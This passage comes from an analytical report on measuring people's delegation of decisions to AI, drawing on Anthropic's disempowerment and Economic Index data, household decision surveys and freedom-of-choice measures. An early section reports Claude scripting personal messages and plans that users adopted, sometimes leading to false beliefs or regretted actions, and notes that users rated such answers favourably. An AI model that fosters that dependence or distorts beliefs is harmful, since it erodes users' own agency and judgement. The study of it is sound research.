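Severe cases are rare, as the published accounts emphasise. The moderate rate for actions is more informative about delegation. Users handed over significant decisions in nearly one conversation in a hundred, and this was the most common of the three kinds at both the mild and the moderate level. Typically, Claude wrote complete scripts for messages to partners or relatives, or step-by-step plans, and users accepted them with little change. In one group of conversations, it supplied romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for this help and seldom pushed back.

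Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5 per cent on society and culture or health, and under 1 per cent on software. A chart in Anthropic's summary has somewhat higher figures, including about 9.5 per cent for relationships, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates.

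Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since few people who regret a message go back and tell the chatbot.

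### How far to trust the ratings

To validate the model's ratings, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. The labeller and the model agreed exactly on 74 per cent of ratings and were within one level of each other on 96 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because each scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference can move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate", the lowest level included in the domain rates. Because there was only one labeller, the test could not measure how often two people would agree. In a separate test, the screening model wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

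False alarms are a bigger problem for the severe rates. The model rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 150 of the conversations that passed the screen, about 735 of the 1,140, nearly two-thirds, would be false alarms. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture and warn against treating them as precise estimates.

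### Approval and the rise over time

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. It stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

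People who rate conversations are an unusual group, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Even so, the result casts doubt on using satisfaction scores to detect lost agency. It could also affect how companies train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts to test a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so training on such scores alone may not remove the problem.

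In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and new models would more likely cause a sudden jump. Users also brought more personal subjects to Claude, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

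The rise could also come from a fall in the total number of rated conversations. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 300 are complaints about simple mistakes and 30 have disempowerment potential. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the total falls to 800, and the same 30 conversations make up 3.75 per cent of it, up from 3 per cent. The rise is a reason to collect better data, but weak evidence that any given user is handing over more than before.

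### Conversations that hand over a whole task

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, counts delegation more directly. It classes a conversation as "directive" if the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the directive share of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November. The wider category of "automated" use, which also includes conversations where the user mainly feeds back corrections, made up 45 per cent of conversations in November. "Augmented" use, in which people learn, check their work or develop it with Claude, made up 52 per cent.

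Augmented use rose slightly again by February 2026, according to the March edition by Anthropic (2026). PPC Land, a trade publication, puts it at 53 per cent. People who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks. Over the same three months, personal conversations grew from 35 to 42 per cent of the total. Disempowerment potential is concentrated in personal subjects, so this shift alone could raise its overall rate.

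Some delegation has moved out of the chat window, so these figures do not show that it has stopped growing. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works as an agent, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. To produce a blog post, the median chat or office conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single instruction.

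A directive conversation also may not involve a decision the person cares about. "Translate this document" and "write to my sister and tell her I'm not coming" are both directive, and the Index counts each as one conversation, regardless of the stakes.

### From conversations to people

Both sources count conversations, and it is hard to tell from a rate per conversation how many people are affected. The moderate rate for action distortion is 1 in 113. If every user had 150 conversations a month and these cases were spread at random, almost three-quarters of users would have at least one in a month. If they all came from people who used Claude this way in half their conversations, fewer than 2 per cent of users would be involved. The first pattern would suggest that most people occasionally ask for a script, and the second that a small group has handed over much of its life. Sharma and colleagues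 looked at each conversation in isolation, so their data cannot distinguish the two.

Linking conversations to the people who had them would help. In its June edition, Anthropic connected survey answers from about 9,700 users to as many as 20 sessions each, using methods meant to protect privacy. Researchers can then calculate a delegation share for each person and compare it with what that person reports. The sample is far from representative, since only 12 per cent are women, but the design is right, and a panel could repeat it every year.

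Even linked chatbot logs omit the decisions people never discuss with the chatbot. A log doesn't record the job someone accepted after talking to her father, what she asked another company's assistant, or the choices her employer's software made for her. Logs can provide examples of delegation and early signs of change, but the denominator, the total number of decisions a person makes, has to come from lists and diaries.

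### Which of the six people the counts would register

Suppose researchers had surveyed the six people before and after AI became involved in their decisions. Ines's plain share would fall sharply because her agent now picks the groceries. Her weighted share would fall less, unless she gave the village shop a high weight. Both shares would fall even though her effective power is unchanged.

A count of self-made decisions would show no change for the three people who have lost effective power. Martin taps "approve" and would say that he decided. Yusuf compares twenty jobs and picks one, so his decision counts as self-made although an algorithm chose the twenty. If a survey asked Helen who fills in her shift form, she would say that she does, as she always has. If it asked who sets her shifts, she would once have said her manager and would now say the software, and both answers score zero.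 Conversation logs would not help, because the three need not have discussed the matter with a chatbot.

Rosa still chooses her appointments, and her shares would stay the same unless the survey counted how to book as a separate decision.

Tomas's weighted share would rise, because he now decides which bills to pay and which to dispute. Someone reading the logs could easily conclude that he decides less. If he asks his AI system to write to the heating company and sends what it produces, the Economic Index's method would class the conversation as directive and add it to the count of tasks that people have handed over.

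## Asking who decides when AI has a part in the decision

Whether a decision counts as a person's own depends on how an interviewer asks about it. Most of what researchers know about asking who decides comes from studies of marriage. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), national household surveys that have covered more than 90 countries since 1984, include a short set of questions, or *module*, about which spouse decides what. Comparisons of husbands' and wives' answers have revealed several faults in this module, and most of these faults get worse when an AI system takes part in the decision.

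### The standard question

EMERGE's *Demographic and Health Survey Phase 8 (DHS-8)* reproduces questions from the eighth version of the survey. The interviewer asks a married woman "Who usually makes decisions about health care for yourself". She can answer that she does, her husband or partner does, they decide jointly, or someone else does. EMERGE also lists questions about major household purchases and about how the couple use her earnings and his. The DHS Program's *Participation in Decision Making* also covers decisions about visits to family or relatives.

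The usual score covers health care, large purchases and visits. A woman counts as taking part in a decision if she makes it alone or jointly with her husband. Analysts report the percentage of women who take part in all three decisions and the percentage who take part in none. If an answer is missing, they assume someone else decides.

Scoring "alone" and "jointly" both as full participation hides large differences. In examples from WEDGE's *Women's Household Decision-Making Agency*, women in Peru more often said they decided alone, while women in India and the Philippines more often said they decided jointly.

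After asking who decides about the woman's health care, the interviewer asks whether permission, money, distance or not wanting to go alone is a big problem when she needs a doctor. A woman who decides for herself to see a doctor but can't pay for the visit has no effective choice, and her answer to the first question would not show this.

### What husbands and wives disagree about

Annan, Donald and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Power*, compared the answers of 71,274 married couples in 23 African countries. Interviewers asked husband and wife separately who usually decides on major household purchases, and their answers differed in 47.5 per cent of couples. In the most common disagreement (15.8 per cent), the wife said they decided jointly and the husband said he decided alone. In another 13.6 per cent, the wife said her husband decided and he said they decided jointly.

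These disagreements almost cancel out in the totals. The share of women who decided alone or jointly was 57.3 per cent by the wives' answers and 56.2 per cent by the husbands'. Yet a third of the women who said they took part had husbands who said that the husband decided alone.

Careless answering doesn't explain why spouses disagree about who decides, because random answers would not have produced the pattern that Annan and colleagues found in women's weight. They compared other women with those in couples who agreed that the husband decided. Women who claimed more say than their husbands granted them were 1.9 percentage points less likely to be underweight, and women whose say both spouses acknowledged were 2.9 points less likely. The comparison adjusts for wealth and other circumstances, but it can't show that having a say made the women healthier.

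Liaqat, Donald and colleagues surveyed 421 farming couples in the Philippines to find out why spouses disagree about who makes household decisions. Husbands and wives gave different answers 50.2 per cent of the time. When they had to name the one person who usually makes the final decision if they disagree, 80 per cent of couples gave the same name. They also agreed more often about the process that led to a decision than about who had made it. Three of the researchers summarise these results in the World Bank's *Why do spouses disagree about who makes household decisions?*

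The researchers conclude that spouses mostly know what happened but mean different things by "deciding". Women may count taking part in the discussion, while men may count having the last word. Couples agreed less about activities they share, but they should have agreed more if the cause were not knowing what the other spouse was doing. Asking about a specific activity instead of a broad one made no difference.

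Researchers found a similar pattern in Bangladesh with questions from the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, a measure of women's agency and inclusion in farming. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, calls the disagreement there substantial and systematic. IFPRI's *He says, she says* found that women were more likely to report joint decisions, and men to report that the man decided alone. Hindin (2005), in *Measuring gender dynamics*, concluded from surveys and from interviews in Zimbabwe that researchers need to distinguish joint input from joint final say.

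Comparing spouses can show that a question is ambiguous, but not which questions track agency best. In *Using machine learning and qualitative interviews to design a five-question survey module for women's agency*, Jayachandran, Biradavolu and Cooper (2023) held long interviews with 209 married women in Haryana, India, scored each woman's agency from what she said, and searched a large set of survey questions for the five that best predicted the scores. The five did as well as the full set. Their method would suit questions about AI, though the five questions were chosen for wives in one Indian state.

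### Whether the person could decide

*Measuring Empowerment in Practice* (Alsop and Heinsohn, 2005), a World Bank paper, contains a draft follow-up question that helps to separate wives who are glad to leave a decision to their husbands from wives who have no say. The interviewer first asks who normally decides about household spending, education and health, politics, marriage and religion, and then asks to what degree respondents feel they can make their own decisions on these matters if they want to. The four answers run from "to a very high degree" to "not at all".

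Alkire describes a narrower version, a yes-or-no question asked only of people who decide neither alone nor jointly. This saves time in a survey about marriage, but in a survey about AI it would miss the people who most need the follow-up. Someone who approves whatever an AI system proposes will probably say "I decide", and the interviewer will move on. Everyone should therefore get the question, as in Alsop and Heinsohn's draft.

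The word "can" also means something different when the question is about AI. A wife who can't decide about money usually lacks her husband's consent. A person who can't decide without an AI system is more likely to lack a skill, or to be dealing with a company that offers no other option. The interviewer has to ask which it is, but learns only what the person believes, and that may be wrong if they haven't tried in years to manage without the system.

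### Why a fifth answer is not enough

The easiest way to update the standard module would be to add "an AI system" to the list of answers. Martin, who approves proposals for his pension without reading them, would still say that he decides. He is right if deciding means having the last word, but his answer wouldn't show that the AI system chose the timing, purpose and investments.

Someone else in Martin's position might take "deciding" to mean comparing investments, and would answer "an AI system". If the share of people giving that answer rose over several years, researchers could not tell whether people were handing over more decisions or had started using the word "decide" differently. The answer "jointly" would be no clearer, because a person could mean that they had argued with a chatbot for an hour or glanced at its suggestion before tapping "yes".

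### Asking about six stages

Spouses agree more about how a decision was made than about who made it, so the interviewer should ask what happened at each stage. The draft below refers to one particular decision, such as the household's most recent insurance purchase. Researchers can choose topics from the list of ten life domains.

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Raising the question | Who or what first brought up that this needed deciding? |
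| Setting the aim | Before you saw any options, who or what settled what mattered most, such as price or quality? |
| Finding options | Who or what found the options you saw? As far as you know, were those all the options there were? |
| Choosing | Did anyone or anything recommend one option? If so, did you accept it unread, accept it after reading it, compare it with others first, change it, or refuse it? |
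| Carrying out | Who or what placed the order, sent the letter or filled in the form? |
| Reversing | Could you still change or cancel this? Have you ever tried to with a decision like this one? Did it work? |

The "who or what" questions all use the same list of answers, and respondents can pick more than one: I did; someone in my household; someone outside it; an app, website or other computer system; nobody; don't know. "Nobody" is included mainly for the second stage, because users of many automated services are never asked what they want, and a respondent forced to name somebody would probably name themselves.

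The three questions about reversing a decision follow a sequence that Alsop and Heinsohn drafted about elected representatives. Their interviewer asks whether there are ways to hold the representative to account, whether the respondent has used them, and whether they worked. The second and third questions matter because a cancel button that nobody has tried is weaker evidence of control than one that has worked.

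Researchers can score each stage 1 if the respondent did it, alone or with other people, and 0 if not. Choosing should score 1 only if the respondent compared at least two options, or changed or refused the recommendation. Reversing scores 1 if the respondent could still change or cancel the decision.

Everyone who mentions an app, website or computer system at any stage answers two follow-up questions. The first adapts Alsop and Heinsohn's question: "If you had wanted to make this decision without the system, to what degree could you have done so?" People who answer "to a small degree" or "not at all" then say what would have stopped them, such as having no other way to make it, not knowing how, or lacking time or money. They also say whether they could have made the decision before they had the system.

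In the second follow-up, the interviewer asks how many recommendations of this kind the person received in the past three months, and how many they accepted unread, accepted after reading, changed, and refused. The *override share* is the number changed or refused divided by the number received.

A low override share is not necessarily a bad sign. Ines has little to correct because her agent follows her detailed instructions about the family's food. A low share is more worrying if the person also accepts recommendations without reading them and has never told the system what they want.

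The override share is also reliable only when a person gets a fair number of recommendations. Martin gets about four a year. Someone who refuses a quarter of such proposals on average has a 32 per cent chance of refusing none of the four. Over three years that chance falls to about 3 per cent, but few people can remember that far back. For rare decisions, asking the company for its records is therefore better.

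### A household's choice of insurance

Suppose a couple, Carys and Dewi, renew their home insurance every spring. Last year, Dewi opened the renewal letter. They agreed that the policy had to cover floods, because a river runs past the garden. Carys rang three insurers, they picked a policy together, and Dewi paid. Either of them could have cancelled it by phone.

This year an AI assistant in Carys's banking app told her the policy was about to run out. It looked for the cheapest cover and recommended one policy. Carys read the price, mentioned it to Dewi and tapped "approve", and the assistant bought the policy. She can cancel it in the app, which Dewi can't use.

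If an interviewer asked who usually decides about insurance, each would probably say "jointly" in both years. Under the DHS scoring, each would get full marks both times, so nothing would seem to have changed, but the staged module gives a different result.

| Stage | Carys, last year | Carys, this year | Dewi, last year | Dewi, this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
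| Setting the aim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finding options | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carrying out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **1** | **5** | **0** |

Both have lost direct control, and Dewi has dropped out of the decision entirely, which "jointly" would have concealed.

Whether they have lost effective power depends mostly on the second row. Nobody told the assistant about the river, so it would have recommended the same policy however much they cared about floods. If Carys had told it to insist on flood cover and it had done so, the couple would have got what they wanted, but her total would have risen only to 2, half of last year's. Researchers should publish the six stages separately, because the total shows how much of the work people did themselves, and they may have wanted to do less.

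### AI that people do not notice

People cannot report AI involvement they don't know about. The draft questions therefore mention apps, websites and computer systems, which people can recognise, and avoid the term "AI", which they may not apply to a list of search results. The interviewer should also write down the name of the product or company. Researchers can then check whether it ranks, recommends or acts, instead of relying on respondents to know.

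That record also helps researchers avoid a false alarm. A television programme about ranking algorithms might lead thousands of people to change their answer from "I found the options" to "a website did", even if they shopped exactly as before that year. If the products had not changed either, the researchers would know that awareness had risen without any increase in delegation.

"Don't know" needs to remain a separate category. The DHS counts a missing answer as someone else deciding, which may be reasonable for a married couple. If surveys about AI did the same, they would count people's uncertainty about how a website works as evidence that they had lost control.

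### Testing the wording

Before using the module, researchers should hold *cognitive interviews*, in which people answer draft questions and explain aloud what they took them to mean. Researchers should check how people understand "recommend", because some may not think of the first item on a list as a recommendation, and "could", which people may take to mean "would I be allowed to?"

*Vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people, help show how respondents understand the word "decide". For *How do couples in rural Tanzania make decisions?* (2024), researchers interviewed couples, validated a set of vignettes and then ran a household survey. IFPRI's *Unpacking joint decision making* offers a module in which respondents judge a hypothetical couple's decisions about large purchases, partly because the answer options "wife, husband, joint" may be too crude to show how much influence each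 spouse has. An interviewer could similarly describe Martin's pension and ask who decided. Since all respondents hear the same facts, differences between their answers must come from how they understand the facts and the word "decide".

Memory is another source of error, and probably a larger one for the early stages. Carys may remember tapping "approve" but not whether she or the app first raised the renewal. Recall is easier when the question is about the last occasion instead of what "usually" happens, and people can look up the confirmation message during the interview. To estimate how much error remains, researchers can repeat the questions with some respondents two weeks later, or compare answers with the app's log. The log provides a second account, as a spouse's report does in studies of marriage, although it doesn't record what Carys and Dewi said to each other.

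The wording also has to stay the same for results to be comparable over time, but the DHS module has changed repeatedly. The DHS Program notes that interviewers at first put the questions to unmarried women too, put them only to married women from about 2004, and stopped asking about daily purchases after a revision in 2014. Another version, in Data for Impact's *Participation of women in household decision making index*, uses the wording who "usually has the final say". The Philippine results suggest that this would get different answers from "who usually makes decisions", so a researcher who switched between them could report a trend when nothing had changed.

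AI products change quickly, so the stages and the list of answers should stay fixed, and only the examples that the interviewer reads out, such as the names of popular assistants, should change from year to year. If a question has to change, half the respondents should get the old wording and half the new for one year, so that researchers can measure how the wording affects the answers.

### The delegation people want

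The staged module records what happened, but not whether people are happy with it. Alsop and Heinsohn's interviewer asks how involved people feel in decisions about local public services, and how much more or less involved they would like to be. In two recent studies, people answered similar questions about AI.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as booking travel, keeping a journal and managing subscriptions, and showed each person one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People chose "the entire amount" in 15 per cent of the 2,601 answers and "none" in 16 per cent. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (everything), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while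 mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51.

Trust was the strongest influence the researchers found. People who trusted the AI agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. Those who feared that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less automation. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors.

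Wheeler and colleagues conclude that surveys should distinguish how much work the AI system does, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has authority over important steps. This supports asking about the stages of a decision. They also report a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of important decisions.

The evidence for this preference is weaker. When people described in their own words how AI should do a task, only 8.8 per cent of usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final say. Nobody had asked them about approval, though, and many may have taken it for granted. More than half of the sample used a chatbot or similar system every day, so other Americans may have different preferences.

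*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) covers 844 tasks in 104 American occupations and introduces the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement. At H1, the lowest, an AI agent does the task alone. At H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot do the task without continuous human involvement. Workers said which level they wanted, and AI experts judged which level was technically necessary. Wheeler and colleagues report that workers most often wanted an equal partnership, and that for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

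"Agency" in this scale's name means involvement in a task, which is close to direct control. Ines would rate her food shopping near the bottom of the scale, although she has kept effective power over it.

Both studies measured how much people want to delegate to AI, but not how much they actually delegate. Someone who wants an equal partnership with AI may approve everything unread when they are tired, and someone who wants no AI may have no other way to book a doctor. Wheeler and colleagues did ask whether people had ever used AI for the task, but a "yes" could mean that they had tried it once or that they used it every day.

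The question about how much people want to delegate is most useful alongside the staged module. If Dewi said he wanted AI to do "a little" of the insurance, his row of zeros would suggest an unwelcome loss, whereas an answer of "the entire amount" would suggest relief. Even then, people's wishes may follow their habits. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, but their data can't show whether using AI caused that preference or resulted from it.

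### What the six people would answer

Like the count of self-made decisions, the standard question would miss every loss except Ines's, and it might register hers only if she answers that her agent decides.

The staged module describes Ines correctly. She sets the aim, she can take the shopping back with one tap, and she wants the agent to do the rest.

It also registers Martin's loss, if he admits to not reading the proposals. His company raises the question, nobody has asked him what he wants, and he has not changed or refused any of the recommendations. Some people will be embarrassed to say that they approve things unread, so the interviewer could ask what the last proposal recommended, which Martin would not know.

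Yusuf's case is harder to detect. A website found vacancies for him before and still does, so his answer about who found the options would not change. If he believes the twenty jobs he sees are all there are, the module depends on the researchers' knowledge of how the site works.

The module mostly fails for Helen. She would say that she gives her preferences on a form and her manager arranges the shifts, but she would be wrong about the manager. If she had tried and failed to get a shift changed, the questions about reversing decisions would record that. Otherwise, someone would have to ask the supermarket how it arranges shifts.

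Rosa and Tomas show why the follow-up about deciding without AI needs a comparison with the past. Rosa's stages hardly change, but she would answer that she could not book an appointment at all without the system, because there is no other way to do it. Tomas would also answer "not at all" about disputing a bill, because he cannot read his letters himself. The two answers look like the same loss unless the follow-up also asks whether they could do these things before the system came. Rosa would say yes, at the reception desk, and Tomas would say no.

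## Measuring the range of options a person has

A person can make every decision alone and still have little to choose from. Someone who compares the only two flats available to her may do as much of the work of deciding as someone who compares twenty, and both people would get the same score on a survey about who decides. Economists and philosophers have therefore tried to measure the options themselves. They use the term *opportunity set* for the options from which a person can choose one, and they look for a rule for judging which of two sets offers more freedom of choice.

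### Three axioms that lead to counting

The best-known rule comes from Pattanaik and Xu's *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), which proposes three axioms, each of which looks harmless. Here A ≿ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ∼ B means that the two offer the same amount.

1. Sets with only one option all offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice: {x} ∼ {y}.
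2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank. If z is in neither set, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}.

Anyone who accepts all three axioms, and whose rankings are transitive, has to rank sets by the number of options in them. Suppose a person could get to work by bus, car, train or bike. The first axiom gives {bus} ∼ {car} and {train} ∼ {bike}. Adding the train to both sides of the first comparison gives {bus, train} ∼ {car, train}, and adding the car to both sides of the second gives {car, train} ∼ {car, bike}. So {bus, train} ∼ {car, bike}, and the same steps make any two pairs equal. The second axiom gives {bus, train} ≻ {bus}, and adding the car to both sides gives {bus, train, car} ≻ {bus, car}. Because all pairs rank equally, any three options rank above any two. The same argument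 extends to larger sets.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, found that measuring freedom reduces to counting options mainly because of the first axiom, which treats all single options alike and so discards everything about them except their number. He weakened the second axiom, so that an extra option might leave freedom unchanged, and kept only half of the third, so that a ranking had to survive adding an option to both sets but not removing one. The only rules left count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it.

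### Near-identical options and unwanted ones

According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Pattanaik and Xu thought the rule of counting options so naive that at least one of its axioms had to be wrong, and they thought it was the third. In their example, one traveller can go only by train and another only by blue car, so neither has a choice. If both can now also take a red car, the axioms imply that they are equally free, although the second traveller has gained only a choice of colour. Counting would likewise give an assistant that suggests three branches of the same hotel chain the same score as one that suggests a hotel, a campsite and a friend's spare room.

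Counting options also gives full weight to those nobody wants, though many people seem to judge freedom by counting. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the insurance plans of two imaginary men. Each plan covered one to three hospitals, each rated out of 100 for staff and comfort. When one plan had an extra hospital within a point of the other two on both ratings, 72.9 per cent said that plan gave more freedom of choice. When the extra hospital scored 20 and 30, against about 70 and 90 for the others, 55.2 per cent still said so.

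When asked which plan was better, only 24.6 per cent preferred the plan with the terrible extra hospital, and 27.6 per cent preferred the plan without it. Over all fifteen comparisons, a rule based mainly on the number of options best fitted how 68 per cent of participants judged freedom, but how only 16 per cent judged which plan was better. A survey that asks people how much choice they have will therefore probably measure how many options they see, and a company could improve its score by adding poor options to its lists.

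### Counting kinds of option

One fix is to count kinds of options. Pattanaik and Xu proposed this themselves in 2000, and Ryan's *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012) sets out the method. The researcher first decides which pairs of options are similar, then sorts the options into as few groups as possible, with every pair in a group being similar. The blue car and the red car form one group, and the train forms another.

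Two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. If trains up to twenty minutes apart count as similar, the 9.20 is similar to both the 9.00 and the 9.40, but the 9.00 is not similar to the 9.40, so the three trains make two groups.

Van Hees objects that this method allows only "similar" or "not similar", so a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Van Hees also shows that the alternative that seems natural, in which an option adds more freedom the further it is from those a person already has, leads to contradictions. For example, suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, and distance is measured from a new holiday to the nearest one in the set. If {1} and {4} offer equal freedom, then {1, 3} offers more than {3, 4}, because the three-week holiday is further from 1 than from 4. The two-week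 holiday is one week from the nearest in each set, so adding it leaves {1, 2, 3} with more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. Adding the two-week holiday before the three-week one gives the opposite result.

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, rank sets by their two most dissimilar options, without using numerical distances. This is consistent, but in their own example, walking and the train offer as much diversity as walking, the train, a bike and a car, which they admit is counterintuitive. The grouping method is crude but the most practical for surveys, provided researchers publish their rule for what counts as similar and keep it the same from year to year.

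### Counting what someone might reasonably want

The other main fix takes preferences into account. Standard economics values a set of options by its best option, so adding a rotten apple to a good one does not change the set's value. Sen's shopper example challenged this rule, and many of the people Ferreira and colleagues surveyed also disagreed with it. When respondents thought one plan gave more freedom even though its best hospital was no better, they also judged that plan better overall 48 per cent of the time.

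A compromise is to count an option only if a reasonable person might like it best. A good apple and a good orange both count, because some people prefer each, but a rotten apple does not. Foster describes a stricter version, in which set A offers at least as much freedom as set B only if, under every reasonable preference, A contains something at least as good as the best option in B. This leaves many pairs of sets unranked, because one person's favourite may be in A and another's in B.

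The result depends on which preferences the researcher calls reasonable. Foster notes that if the list contains only one preference, his rule ranks sets by their best option, and if it contains every possible preference, one set ranks above another only if it contains everything in the other and more. A list that is too short could also remove options that matter. For example, a researcher who assumed that nobody would reasonably pay more for the same carrots would remove Ines's village shop. Van Hees objects more fundamentally that preferences affect the value of freedom but not its amount. Someone who wants to know whether people are worse off also needs to know the value of their freedom, so it makes sense to report the number of kinds of options both before and after removing options that hardly anyone would want.

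### Eight buttons and three bits

The measures so far take for granted that a person who picks an option gets it. A measure from research on artificial agents drops that assumption. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it in 2005 as a measure of control for any agent that can act and sense. They define *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it later senses. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains the idea as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". In symbols,

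Empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the action, S is what the agent senses later, and I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between them, the amount that S reveals about A. The maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions.

Suppose a machine has eight buttons, and each produces a different drink. An observer who sees only the drink can tell which button a person pressed. If the person presses each button equally often, identifying the button takes three yes-or-no questions, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the drink carries three bits of information. No other mix of presses would make the drink carry more, so the person's empowerment is three bits. If the eight buttons produced only four drinks, with two buttons for each, it would be two bits. If the machine poured drinks at random regardless of the button pressed, it would be zero, however many buttons there were.

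Empowerment does not rise when options are duplicated, and it detects a choice that has no effect. But it does not measure whether a person knows what each option does. If someone peels the labels off a drinks machine with eight buttons for eight different drinks, empowerment stays at three bits, because the wiring is the same and the formula assumes the best possible use of it. Yet a person who wants tea now has a one-in-eight chance of getting it. She can learn what the buttons do by trying them, but nobody can learn about pensions that way.

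Researchers can correct the measure by counting only the outcomes a person can foresee. With a drinks machine, the researcher asks her to name a drink before she presses a button, then measures how much information the named drink carries about the one she gets. The result is zero bits if the buttons have no labels, and two bits if she knows what four of them dispense and we count only the drinks she can get on purpose.

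Even the repaired figure does not account for what the outcomes are worth. A choice among eight colours of night-light scores the same as a choice among eight treatments for cancer. Alexander Turner and co-authors, who study how AI systems might come to seek power, use a measure they call POWER, which is roughly the average, over many possible goals, of the best result an agent could achieve for each goal from its current position. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, one for each drink, and getting the right drink is worth 1. The average is 1 for the full machine and 0.5 for a machine with four working buttons. Removing the labels makes no difference here either, because the definition assumes that the agent acts perfectly. A researcher studying people would have to use the results those people would actually get, which average one-eighth without labels.

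Foster describes a similar 1995 proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which gives each possible preference a probability and averages how well a set of options serves them. Both proposals need a weighted list of goals, so they face the same difficulty as the list of reasonable preferences.

### Asking people what they could do

Nobody can apply these formulas to a whole life. Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, writes that researchers had yet to measure anyone's full set of opportunities more than thirty years after Sen proposed judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Researchers can't observe the opportunities people turn down, so they must infer them from incomes or choices, using assumptions about how people behave. People also think of new things to do, which no list made in advance would include.

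Anand, Santos and Smith (2008), in *The measurement of capabilities*, reply that researchers do not need a complete list, only indicators of how large the set is. They identify five kinds of survey question that can supply them, all of which would work for AI:

| Kind of question | An example about AI |
|---|---|
| Outside opportunities | Is there a member of staff you could speak to instead of the system? |
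| Personal ability | Could you compare two pension plans yourself? |
| Constraints | Has anything stopped you from switching to another service? |
| What people do, and why | Do you book through the system because you prefer to, or because there is no other way? |
| What people experience, where nearly everyone would want to avoid it | Has a system refused you something without giving a reason? |

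The fourth kind is the most useful here, because it separates people who chose a service from people who had to use it.

Anand and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 British adults about their opportunities in early 2005, then used a statistical method that groups people with similar answers. One group, about 8 per cent of the sample, had few opportunities in nearly every part of life. Just over half of its members had limited health, a higher share than in any other group. Personality also predicted which group people belonged to, but the researchers could not tell whether it affected people's opportunities or only how they described them. A panel survey would help, because comparing each person's answers with their own from a year earlier removes much of the effect of a stable personality.

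### One answer or three

For a single decision, a researcher can count options directly, especially when software supplied them. Suppose Amina needs a nursery for her son, and her council's website lists ten. Two are full. Another costs more than the nursery next door to it, has a worse inspection report and keeps the same hours. The other seven fall into four kinds: three branches of one chain, two playgroups that open only in the morning, an outdoor nursery, and a nursery at the hospital where she works.

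On the council's website, Amina opens the pages for the outdoor nursery and two branches of the chain. If she instead asks an AI assistant that gives one answer, it names a branch of the chain, and she reads about that. If the assistant gives three answers, it names two branches of the chain and the hospital's nursery, and she reads about all three.

| Where Amina looks | Nurseries shown | Suitable kinds shown | Kinds considered |
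|---|---|---|---|
| The council's list | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| An assistant that gives one answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An assistant that gives three | 3 | 2 | 2 |

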